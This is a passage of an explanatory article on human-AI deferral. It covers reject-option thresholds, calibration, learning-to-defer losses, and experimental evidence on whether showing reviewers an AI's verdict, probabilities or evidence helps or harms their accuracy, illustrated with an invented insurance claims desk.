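# Explanations Shown to Human Reviewers of Cases an AI System Defers

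## How a case reaches a reviewer and what can be shown with it

Many organisations let an AI system decide the cases on which it is confident and have a person decide the rest. Passing a case to a person is called *deferral*, and the person who receives it is the *reviewer*. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes content moderation on online platforms, where a model removes the obviously prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from fraud detection, in which a model handles most of a shop's daily purchases and analysts look at the hardest 5% or so.

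The reviewer always sees the case itself. The *display* is everything else the system puts on the screen, and designers can choose what it includes. By the time a case arrives, the model has usually produced a preferred answer and a confidence level, and has often written reasons. Any of these might help or mislead the reviewer.

The running example is an invented insurance desk that receives 1,000 claims. Its model decides 850 and defers 150 to a reviewer. The model's *verdict* (the answer it would have given) would be right on 90 of the deferred claims, or 60%. A reviewer working from the claim file alone would be right on 105, or 70%. Deferring the 150 claims therefore prevents 15 errors even if the reviewer is shown no explanation.

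### Scores, thresholds and the reject option

In one of the 150 cases, a policyholder claims $4,800 for a kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones that the owner should have noticed. The model uses the file to compute a score of 0.62, which stands for the probability that the claim is valid. The verdict would be "pay", with 62% confidence.

The desk automatically pays claims that score above 0.8 and denies those that score below 0.2. Claims that score in between go to a reviewer, including the one for the kitchen floor.

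One way to set such thresholds is by search. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, take past cases with known answers, try every pair of thresholds on a grid, and keep the pair that gives the model and the person the highest combined accuracy without exceeding a cap on the share of deferred cases. Other designers start from the workload. They fix the *coverage*, which Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, define as the percentage of cases the model decides without human help, and then set the threshold on held-out data to reach it. The desk's coverage is 85%. Staffing thus partly determines which cases count as hard. If the desk hired more reviewers and widened the band, easier claims would also be deferred, and the model's 60% would probably rise.

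The theory behind the two thresholds is older than any of these systems. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount c. If p is the probability that a claim is valid, paying it has an expected cost of 1 − p and denying it has an expected cost of p. The model should take the cheaper of the two, unless declining is cheaper still. For yes-or-no cases, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) puts the rule in three lines:

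- answer yes if p > 1 − c
- answer no if p < c
- decline if p lies between c and 1 − c

With c = 0.2, these are the desk's thresholds. Paying for the kitchen floor has an expected loss of 0.38, nearly twice the 0.2 assigned to a review. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a general form of the rule for any measure of loss, which is to decline whenever the expected loss of the model's answer reaches c. An insurer could use that form to treat a wrongly paid $50,000 claim as worse than a wrongly paid $500 one.

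### Calibration

All of this assumes that a score of 0.62 means the model has a 62% chance of being right. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the verdicts given at 70% confidence are correct. If the desk's model is calibrated on the deferred claims, its average confidence on them is 60%.

Calibration is always relative to some way of grouping cases. In the definition that Nalisnick and colleagues use, a model is calibrated if the probability it gives an answer equals the share of cases in the same group for which that answer is true. Cases are usually grouped by confidence level. If all claims were in a single group, a model could be calibrated by giving each one the same probability of being valid, equal to the overall share of valid claims, and nobody would learn anything about a particular claim. Calibration is much harder to achieve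 with finer groups, such as claims for water damage in old houses. A model can be well calibrated over 1,000 claims but badly calibrated on a type of claim that goes mostly to reviewers.

When a model is overconfident, some of its wrong verdicts never reach a reviewer. If the model attached 90% confidence to verdicts that were right 60% of the time, the desk would never defer those claims. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did poorly when the probability estimates were far off. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the problem grew with modern neural networks, whose calibration could worsen even as their accuracy improved. It also popularised temperature scaling, a simple fix that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into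 probabilities.

Language models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. On a set of chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 0.838, while many of the other eleven models had confidence scores clustered near the maximum. Choosing the most accurate model does not ensure good calibration, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

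Small errors in a model's probabilities usually don't change how a claim is routed. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But a reviewer who sees "62%" on a screen uses the number itself, so even a small error can mislead them. A model can therefore be calibrated well enough to decide which claims to defer, but not well enough to show its probabilities to reviewers.

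### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining. In practice, a person then decides the case, and that person makes more mistakes on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, accounted for these mistakes in the training objective and named the result *learning to defer*. In their example, a melanoma detection model is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind and has low confidence when judging it. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at non-pigmented melanoma, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

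Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the simplest version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here x is the case file, y the right answer, h(x) the model's verdict and m the reviewer's answer. The routing rule r(x) is 0 when the model decides and 1 when it defers. Each 1{…} is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The formula adds the model's errors on the cases it keeps to the reviewer's errors on the cases it defers, then divides by the number of cases. At the insurance desk, the reviewer makes 45 errors on the deferred claims, and the model would have made 60 on the same claims.

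The best possible rule under this loss is to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer:

defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The kitchen floor claim, on which the model is 62% sure, should go to a reviewer if reviewers get 70% of pipe claims right, but stay with the model if they get only 55% right. Chow's rule uses a constant c in place of the reviewer's error rate. With c = 0.2, it would never send a reviewer a claim on which the model is 85% sure, even if the reviewer would be right 95% of the time and should therefore get the claim.

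A reviewer can do better than even a perfect reading of the file by using information that isn't in it, as when an adjuster phones the plumber. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this advantage also limits the method, because a routing rule without access to the reviewer's extra information cannot fully determine which cases it will help with.

When designers of a learning-to-defer system train the model and the routing rule together, the model learns only from the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues point out that this makes it useless for advising reviewers, who see only the cases it defers. Showing reviewers probabilities or reasons therefore requires a model that has learned from every kind of case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) achieve this by training the classifier separately from the model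 that predicts reviewers' errors.

The other is the symbol m. The loss contains one answer per reviewer and case, as if that answer would be the same whatever the screen showed. Most early work made this assumption, as Bondi and colleagues note, though reviewers behave differently once told of a deferral. Recent theory has begun to drop it. In Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, the system chooses both who decides a case and what information that decider receives, although the deciders in their tests are other models. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, treat showing information to a person as a decision of its own. They define its value for a case as

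VoI(x) = e₀(x) − e₁(x)

where e₀ is the expected error of a reviewer who does not see the information and e₁ that of one who does. If some display cut the desk's error rate on deferred claims from 30% to 24%, its average value would be 0.06, or nine claims in 150. The value can also be negative, and then the best policy is to show nothing. Nobody can review the same claim afresh both with and without the display, so Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the difference by comparing different people drawn from the same pool.

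### Six displays for one claim

For the kitchen floor, the desk could choose among the following.

| Display | What the reviewer sees beside the claim file |
|---|---|
| Deferral notice | "The system did not decide this claim. Please review it." |
| Evidence | The words "joint corroded" on the plumber's invoice, the policy clause on slow leaks, and three months of water-meter readings |
| Probabilities | Valid 62%, not valid 38% |
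| Rationale | "Pay. Water use jumped on the day the policyholder reported the leak." |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier pipe claims with their outcomes: two valid, one not |
| Cause of the model's doubt | "The meter readings suggest a sudden leak. The invoice suggests a slow one." |

The probabilities and the rationale reveal the AI's verdict. The notice does not, and evidence need not, although a selection of quotations can favor one side. Past cases are in between, since two valid claims out of three looks a lot like a recommendation to pay. The rationale and the cause of doubt are easy to confuse because both are explanations, but the rationale supports "pay", while the cause of doubt explains why the confidence is 62% and not 95%. Real systems often show several of these together, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the reviewer's decision.

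### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementary performance

Whether a display that reveals the verdict helps depends on what happens when the reviewer and the model disagree. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that their errors on the 150 claims are independent. Then the claims divide like this:

| | Reviewer alone right | Reviewer alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Model wrong** | 42 | 18 |

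*Over-reliance* means following the model when it is wrong and the reviewer alone would have been right, which can happen on 42 claims. *Under-reliance* means failing to benefit from the model when it is right. The desk stands to gain on the 27 claims that the reviewer alone would get wrong.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used a broader definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person would have made the same mistake unaided. By that definition, the desk has 60 chances for over-reliance, not 42. The narrower definition, used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), requires that the person started with the right answer and then switched. It is more useful for judging a display, since only those switches make the desk's decisions worse.

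*Complementary performance* occurs when a person and a model together are more accurate than either is alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the error rates of the person, the AI system and the team. On the deferred claims, the team has to beat the 105 that the reviewer gets right alone. A reviewer who always knew whom to believe would get 132 right. One who switched to the model's verdict in a third of all disagreements, with no sense of which verdicts were good, would gain 9 claims, lose 14 and end at 100. A display therefore has to help reviewers distinguish the 27 claims on which only the model is right from the 42 on which only the reviewer is right, rather than just make them take the model more seriously.

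In practice, the model's errors and the reviewer's are seldom independent, because an invoice that confuses one tends to confuse the other. The more the errors overlap, the smaller both numbers get. In the extreme case, where the reviewer is right on every claim the model gets right, the model's verdict adds nothing.

### Why studies of ordinary AI advice do not settle the matter

Most of the large literature on how people use AI advice concerns systems that advise on every case. A reviewer of deferred cases sees only those that are hardest for the model, and this can turn a helpful effect into a harmful one. Suppose that in a study the model is right 90% of the time and the participants, alone, 70%, again with independent errors. Switching to the model's answer in a third of disagreements would raise the participants' accuracy to about 77%. At the insurance desk, the same habit lowers accuracy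 from 70% to about 67%. A display that draws people towards the model could therefore improve accuracy in an experiment, but a desk that adopted it for deferred claims would lose money.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) observed that the earlier studies in which explanations raised team performance all used an AI system significantly more accurate than the people it advised. Raees and Papangelis add that studies of reliance often do not account for task difficulty.

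Deferred cases can also differ in kind from the rest. Pesenti and colleagues show that common deferral methods defer a disproportionate share of cases from the rarer class when the training data are imbalanced. If few of the desk's 1,000 claims are fraudulent, its reviewers may see fraud far more often than the overall rate suggests, and habits formed on ordinary claims will suit the deferred ones poorly.

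Few studies examine people who work behind a deferring model. Pesenti and colleagues count "a handful" of studies on the human side of learning to defer, and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) calls the effects on human decisions underexplored. Much of the evidence on displays therefore comes from ordinary advice studies. This evidence applies best to deferred cases when the studies report separately on cases the model got wrong or was unsure about.

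## The case for showing only that the model deferred

A reviewer who sees only a deferral notice on the kitchen floor claim doesn't learn that the model leans towards paying. The argument for withholding the verdict is that one with a 60% chance of being right can easily do as much harm as good. Withholding it still looks wasteful, since the model has already computed it, and critics complain that reviewers are left without the model's help on the hardest cases.

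### The break-even accuracy

Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that software that flags possible cancers helps people who read mammograms find cancers when it is accurate, but that misses and false alarms both increase when it fails. Whether a display is worth having depends on how often the software fails.

Let g be the number of percentage points a display adds to reviewers' accuracy on cases the model gets right, and l the number it costs them on cases the model gets wrong. If the model is right on a share a of the deferred slice, the net effect is

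a·g − (1 − a)·l

and this is positive only if

a > l / (g + l)

Suppose that at the insurance desk g is 8 and l is 12. The break-even accuracy is then 12/20, or 60%, which is also how often the model is right on deferred claims. Showing the verdict adds 7.2 correct decisions on the 90 claims the model gets right and removes 7.2 on the 60 it gets wrong, so the net effect is zero. With the same g and l, showing the verdict of a model that was right 90% of the time would raise reviewers' accuracy by 6 points.

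The sizes of g and l depend partly on how accurate the reviewers already are, because a verdict can only correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. The desk's reviewers are right on 70% of deferred claims. If their errors are independent of the model's, they have 30 wrong answers to correct in every 100 claims the model gets right, and 70 right answers to lose in every 100 it gets wrong. A g of 8 therefore means that they adopt 27% of the correct verdicts that contradict them, and an l of 12 means that they adopt 17% of the incorrect ones. They can tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent, but they still gain nothing. If they couldn't, and switched equally often in both situations, the break-even accuracy would be 70%, so they would gain only from a model more accurate than they are.

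*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people actually switch, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. People adopted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, switching would correct about nine of the desk's 27 claims on which only the model is right and spoil about eight of the 42 on which only the reviewer is right, a net gain of less than one claim in 150.

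### When the reviewer and the model disagree

Seeing the model's verdict on a yes-or-no claim might not improve even a perfectly rational reviewer's decisions. If errors are independent, the reviewer and the model disagree on 69 of the 150 claims. The reviewer is right on 42 of these (61%) and the model on 27, so the reviewer should keep their own answer when the two disagree, though with less confidence. When they agree, the chance that the reviewer is right rises from 70% to 78%, but the decision stays the same.

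This result depends on the reviewer being equally sure of every claim. Suppose instead that reviewers are right 90% of the time on 75 of the deferred claims and 50% of the time on the other 75. Their average is still 70%. They should keep their own answers on the first group, but on the second the model is right 60% of the time, so adopting its verdicts would raise the number of right answers from 37.5 to 45. Hiding the verdicts would lose those 7.5 extra right answers. In general, reviewers should adopt the model's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own.

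To get those 7.5 extra claims right, reviewers have to know which claims they are bad at. If their doubt were unrelated to their accuracy, following the model on 75 claims they feel unsure about would replace answers that are right 70% of the time with answers that are right 60% of the time, and they would get 7.5 fewer claims right. For most people, doubt is a partial guide to accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public checked factual statements with help from an AI system. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

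The model also has to be right 60% of the time on the claims that puzzle the reviewer. It may be right less often if the same invoices are hard for both, and people don't seem to allow for this. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper on radiologists, who gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and also ignored the correlation between the two. The working paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

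A designer could try to show the verdict only to reviewers who need it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an advisor that offers or withholds a recommendation in each case based on the person's confidence in their first answer and an estimate of how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts it. To use this approach, the desk would have to ask its reviewers for an answer and a confidence level before showing them anything.

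Reviewers can also decide that the file isn't enough to settle the claim and ask for more information. Seeing a verdict may discourage them from doing so. An adjuster who would have phoned the plumber might instead approve the claim after seeing "pay" on the screen. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 participants in which advice that appeared automatically lowered the share of withheld judgements by about 33 percentage points and accuracy by about 20 points. Higher stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to about 13 points but didn't change the effect on withheld judgements.

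### Four messages about wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues ran the founding experiment on what to tell people about a deferral. The task was to decide whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Wind and heat set off these cameras so often that about seven in ten pictures are empty, so a model that discards the empty ones saves volunteers a lot of work. Their model deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

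The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The accuracy figures for the last two messages below are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| Verdict | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice and verdict | about 59% |

Compared with no message, showing the verdict alone added 5.1 points when the model was right and subtracted 8.7 when it was wrong. The model would therefore have to be right 63% of the time (8.7/13.8) for the verdict to break even. The researchers had chosen the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half of them, well below that level. It was right on 57.7% of all deferred images, and at that rate the expected loss would shrink from 1.8 points to about 0.7, a difference few experiments could detect.

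The harm was larger than the benefit mainly because people and the model tended to get the same images wrong. Without seeing a verdict, participants were right on about 66% of the images that the model classified correctly and about 51% of those it misclassified. Correct verdicts could therefore fix about 34 wrong answers in every 100, while incorrect verdicts could spoil about 51 right ones. Correct verdicts raised accuracy by a net 5.1 points, or 15% of the answers they could fix, and incorrect verdicts lowered it by a net 8.7 points, or 17% of the answers they could spoil. Participants thus followed both kinds of verdict at almost the same rate.

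Seeing the verdict raised participants' agreement with the model by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 when it was high. According to the calculation for varying certainty, people should rely on the verdict more when they are unsure, but doing so didn't help these participants, probably because the images that confused them often confused the model too.

The training may have made matters worse. Participants practised on ten images with the model's help, and the model was right on nine, but nobody told them that it would be right only half the time in the test. Insurance reviewers could form the same false impression from the model's record on the claims it decides itself. Misplaced trust can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. The share of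 mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong.

The notice's 3.5-point benefit over no message is harder to apply to a workplace. Participants didn't know that the model had deferred all 80 images, so the notice marked some of them as difficult. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this made people concentrate harder, though they didn't measure time spent. Reviewers whose whole queue consists of deferred claims already know that the model deferred each one. For them, the relevant comparison is between accuracy with the notice alone (61.9%) and with the notice and verdict together (about 59%). The notice did seem to work as a warning. On images the model got wrong, showing the verdict pushed accuracy below chance, to 41.9%, only when there was no notice.

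Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other data or more expert reviewers. They gave the same survey to two people who work with the Serengeti images. The notice helped both, but the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently.

### A larger test with factual statements

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a full deferral system. Their AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a calibrated probability that a statement was true. In a first experiment, 1,501 people saw this probability while judging statements, and the results were used to predict how well other arrangements would work. In the arrangement they predicted would work best, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and left those with a probability between 0.33 and 0.69 to people.

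They predicted that this system would reach 75.1% accuracy if people saw the probability for each deferred statement, and 74.8% if people saw only the average for all deferred statements, with a slightly narrower band of deferred cases. A second experiment found no significant difference between the two. When people had to judge every statement themselves, they predicted that showing the probability would raise accuracy by about 6 points, from 67.3% to 73.5%. Nearly all the value of the AI's opinion came from statements that a deferring system would have decided without a person.

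These results support hiding the AI's opinion only in that hiding it did almost no harm, and showing it did no harm either. One reason may be that participants saw a number, and few people would take "52% likely to be true" as firm advice. A bare "true" might have misled them more. Showing the number also didn't make people put less effort into the uncertain cases. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, so they spent the most time on the statements that a deferring system would send them.

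### Clinicians who saw predictions withheld

Many studies of withholding, such as *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, use simulated reviewers, so they can't show how real people react to being told that a prediction is missing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, who had run a 2023 trial on how AI predictions affect diagnosis, examined this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, adapted from real patients. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and chose whether to give the standard treatment for each condition.

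The clinicians worked through the first three cases without the model. For the other six, 125 of them saw the model's scores for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was likely to mislead them. The figures below cover only the conditions with such scores.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
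| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Overall diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely, so a hospital that looked only at that measure would have judged the notice a success. But Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be more dangerous to patients like these than giving an unneeded one.

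Clinicians may have read silence as "no disease". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this type of mistake an omission error, in which a professional fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent it by requiring clinicians in the withholding group, before continuing, to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. So these clinicians had seen the right interpretation, though some may have forgotten it or clicked through.

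The pattern of errors only partly fits this explanation. If clinicians took silence as a sign of health, they should have missed more conditions and raised fewer false alarms. In their diagnoses, missed conditions did rise, from 39% to 46%, and false alarms fell from 28% to 21%. But unneeded treatments stayed at about 40%. Jabbour and colleagues offer another explanation, that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure may treat the pneumonia and stop looking.

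This second explanation would matter less for the kitchen floor claim, where the model defers a single yes-or-no question. It would matter if the desk's system reported "no sign of fraud" and "amount reasonable" but deferred on whether the policy covered the leak. A reviewer might take the two reassuring results as an answer to the third question. Bondi and colleagues tested only single questions, which may be one reason the notice did better in their experiment.

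Missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, but from 30% to 43% among the other 181. Perhaps experience teaches people what a deferral means. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, but being a physician doesn't seem to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among all physicians. The researchers didn't test these subgroups for statistical significance, and the gap was small for diagnoses, where missed conditions rose by 5 points in the experienced group and 8 in the other. Training could plausibly remove the problem, but this is unproven.

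The study's main limitation as a guide to deferral is that the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right, so the study compared showing nothing with showing bad advice, whereas a real deferral system has to choose between showing nothing and showing advice of uncertain quality. The data still give a rough idea of that choice, because clinicians also saw scores for conditions on which the model was usually right, and those scores raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%. The break-even accuracy can be compared with those from other studies, all measured against people who saw nothing from the AI.

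| Study | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues, wildlife images | 5.1 points | 8.7 points | 63% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, treatments | about 5 points | about 12 points | about 70% |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | about 5.5 points | about 5.3 points | about 49% |

At 60%, the desk's model is below the first two figures and above the third. So the break-even accuracy for ordinary advice can be low enough that the advice would help even on deferred cases.

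These figures also leave out the effect of the notice itself. In the wildlife experiment, the notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Among the clinicians, treatment accuracy was 7 points lower with the notice, though the difference may have been due to chance. If the drop was real, showing verdicts that are right 60% of the time would have done less harm, since by the figures in the table they would lower accuracy by only about 2 points. A designer can't assume that reviewers who see a deferral notice will perform the same as reviewers who don't know about the model.

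### When showing the verdict helps a great deal

The most striking evidence against hiding the model's verdict comes from a study of hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to tell genuine reviews from invented ones. Without help, workers were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Their accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the model's label, "genuine" or "deceptive", and to 74.6% when they were also told that the model was about 87% accurate. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model, without showing its label, raised accuracy only slightly.

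But the model really was right 87% of the time, far more often than the workers. Its label was almost certain to help, and workers would have done best by copying it every time. Lai and Tan acknowledge that machines outperform people by a wide margin on this task, and they leave open how far the results apply elsewhere. Their accuracy figures also cover all reviews, not just the ones that were hardest for the model.

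Their experiment does show that the case for hiding verdicts fails when people can only guess, because even a model that is right 60% of the time can help them. The argument from independent errors favours the reviewer only because the desk's reviewers are more accurate than the model on deferred claims. An organisation can check whether this is true of its own reviewers by recording the hidden verdicts and comparing both the verdicts and the reviewers' answers with the eventual outcomes.

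Lai and Tan also found that a label is hard to discount once people have seen it. Workers followed the model more when the screen gave an accuracy figure, even one of 50%. Highlighting words at random also made them follow it more. Their accuracy and trust returned to about the level of the label alone only when the screen used a plainer wording, that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". Telling reviewers that the model is weak on deferred cases may therefore not stop them from following it.

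Showing people the AI's answer can improve their accuracy on one task and reduce it on another. Giacchetta and colleagues compared decisions made with and without AI support on two datasets. Support lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76% when people judged whether emails were fraudulent, but raised it from about 77% to 85% when they identified objects in noisy images. In the image task, the AI offered a set of likely answers instead of a single one. The researchers also tried giving support only on the cases where a classifier was most uncertain. For emails, this never did better than giving no support. A classifier's uncertainty indicates how hard a case is, but people don't necessarily benefit from support on hard cases.

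The case for hiding the AI's assessment from reviewers depends on people giving it the wrong weight, and on this harming their accuracy more than the assessment helps it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner can't become less accurate by learning the assessment, because they would give it exactly the weight it deserves, which might be none.

### What else the desk can do with a hidden verdict

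A review desk can hide the AI's verdict from the reviewer and still use it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working without AI advice, breaks the tie.

If all errors at the desk were independent, and the second reviewer were also right 70% of the time, the accuracy would be

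(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.742

The desk would get about 111 of the 150 claims right, six more than a single reviewer would, but would need a second reviewer on 69 of them. In all ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer, by about 4.5 points overall.

The gain would probably be smaller on deferred cases. The second person tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, and rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. Compared with people working alone, the method raised accuracy by 15.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 17.2 when the AI was wrong, so it breaks even when the AI is right 52% of the time. At the desk, where the AI is right 60% of the time, the method would add about 2.7 points, or four claims, and would require those 69 extra reviews.

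A simpler option is to let reviewers ask for the verdict. In two experiments with 545 participants, Giacchetta and colleagues let some people decide when to see the AI's answer, up to a limit, and used a trained policy to decide for the others. On emails, people followed the AI 96% of the time when they had asked for its answer and 85% when it appeared without their asking, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On images, people who chose for themselves were less accurate, at 77% against 80%, which suggests that reviewers don't always know when they need the verdict.

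## The case for showing evidence without a verdict

A bare deferral notice protects reviewers from bad advice, but it leaves them with no help from the model on the hardest cases. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object to this lack of help. They also object to the usual alternative, in which the machine offers a decision, because people tend to anchor on it, starting from the machine's answer and adjusting too little. They propose *learning to guide*, in which the machine points out the parts of a case that matter and a person makes every decision.

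For the kitchen floor claim, the guidance could be the plumber's note about the corroded joint, the policy clause and the meter readings. A reviewer might take ten minutes to find these in a long file, or might miss one. The model has already found them, and if its verdict is wrong, the mistake may be in how it weighed them. In that case, showing only the evidence would give the reviewer what the model found without its mistaken verdict.

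### Training a model to write guidance

Banerjee and colleagues built a system for chest X-rays called SLOG. A language model writes a short description of a scan, and a doctor scores how useful the description is for making a diagnosis. Retraining a language model takes far more scores than a doctor has time to give, so SLOG fits a small *surrogate* model that learns to predict them. The language model then trains on the surrogate's scores, by making this quantity as small as possible:

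L − λ · s

Here L is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the text close to real radiology reports. The term s is the surrogate's average score for the descriptions, and λ sets the weight on usefulness. The doctor then scores a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tested only the surrogate, so this work doesn't show whether the guidance improves diagnoses. They also derived the scores from existing reports rather than getting them from doctors. They added 1 for each condition a report described as present and subtracted 1 for each it described as absent. A report that rules out five diseases therefore scores lower than one that never mentions them, although a doctor would learn more from the first.

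A description that covers every possible diagnosis can also be hard to digest. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, propose a system called ConfGuide that decides what to mention:

1. A classifier scores 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart.
2. A conformal method, which uses past scans with known answers, sets a cut-off score so that the list of findings above it leaves out no more than a chosen share of the true ones.
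3. A model that reads both images and text writes arguments for and against each listed finding, and the doctor decides.

Shorter lists leave out more of the findings that are really present. At the setting the researchers chose, the lists averaged about seven findings and omitted 43% of those present, which the doctor could not add back. A more cautious setting would have omitted about 9%, but a typical list would have included 11 or 12 of the 14 findings.

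The researchers tested ConfGuide mainly in simulation, with two language models playing the doctor. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed findings and false alarms. The written arguments raised one simulated doctor's score from 47.1 to 50.8 and the other's from 42.3 to 48.9. But when shown the arguments, neither confirmed any of the nine collapsed lungs in the test, though eight were on the lists. The only human users were two clinicians, who made 15 decisions each. Language models may not anchor or skim as people do, so these scores are weak evidence about human reviewers. *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, by former Google DeepMind researchers who have founded a nonprofit, points out that most research on overseeing AI also uses language models in place of human judges, partly because they are cheaper.

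### Ten displays for the same deferred sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested displays with people on the subset of cases an AI deferred. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and their majority vote set the correct label.

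A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people checked the sentences. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote a rationale for each claim and gave a verdict. A program rejected any output whose quotations didn't match the search results word for word.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The majority answer became the verdict, and the share of runs that gave that answer became the confidence. If 20 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

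The model was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and people recruited online were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. These sentences became the deferred slice, which is 15% of the total, the same share as at the insurance desk. The model's accuracy on them is also almost the same as the accuracy on deferred cases there.

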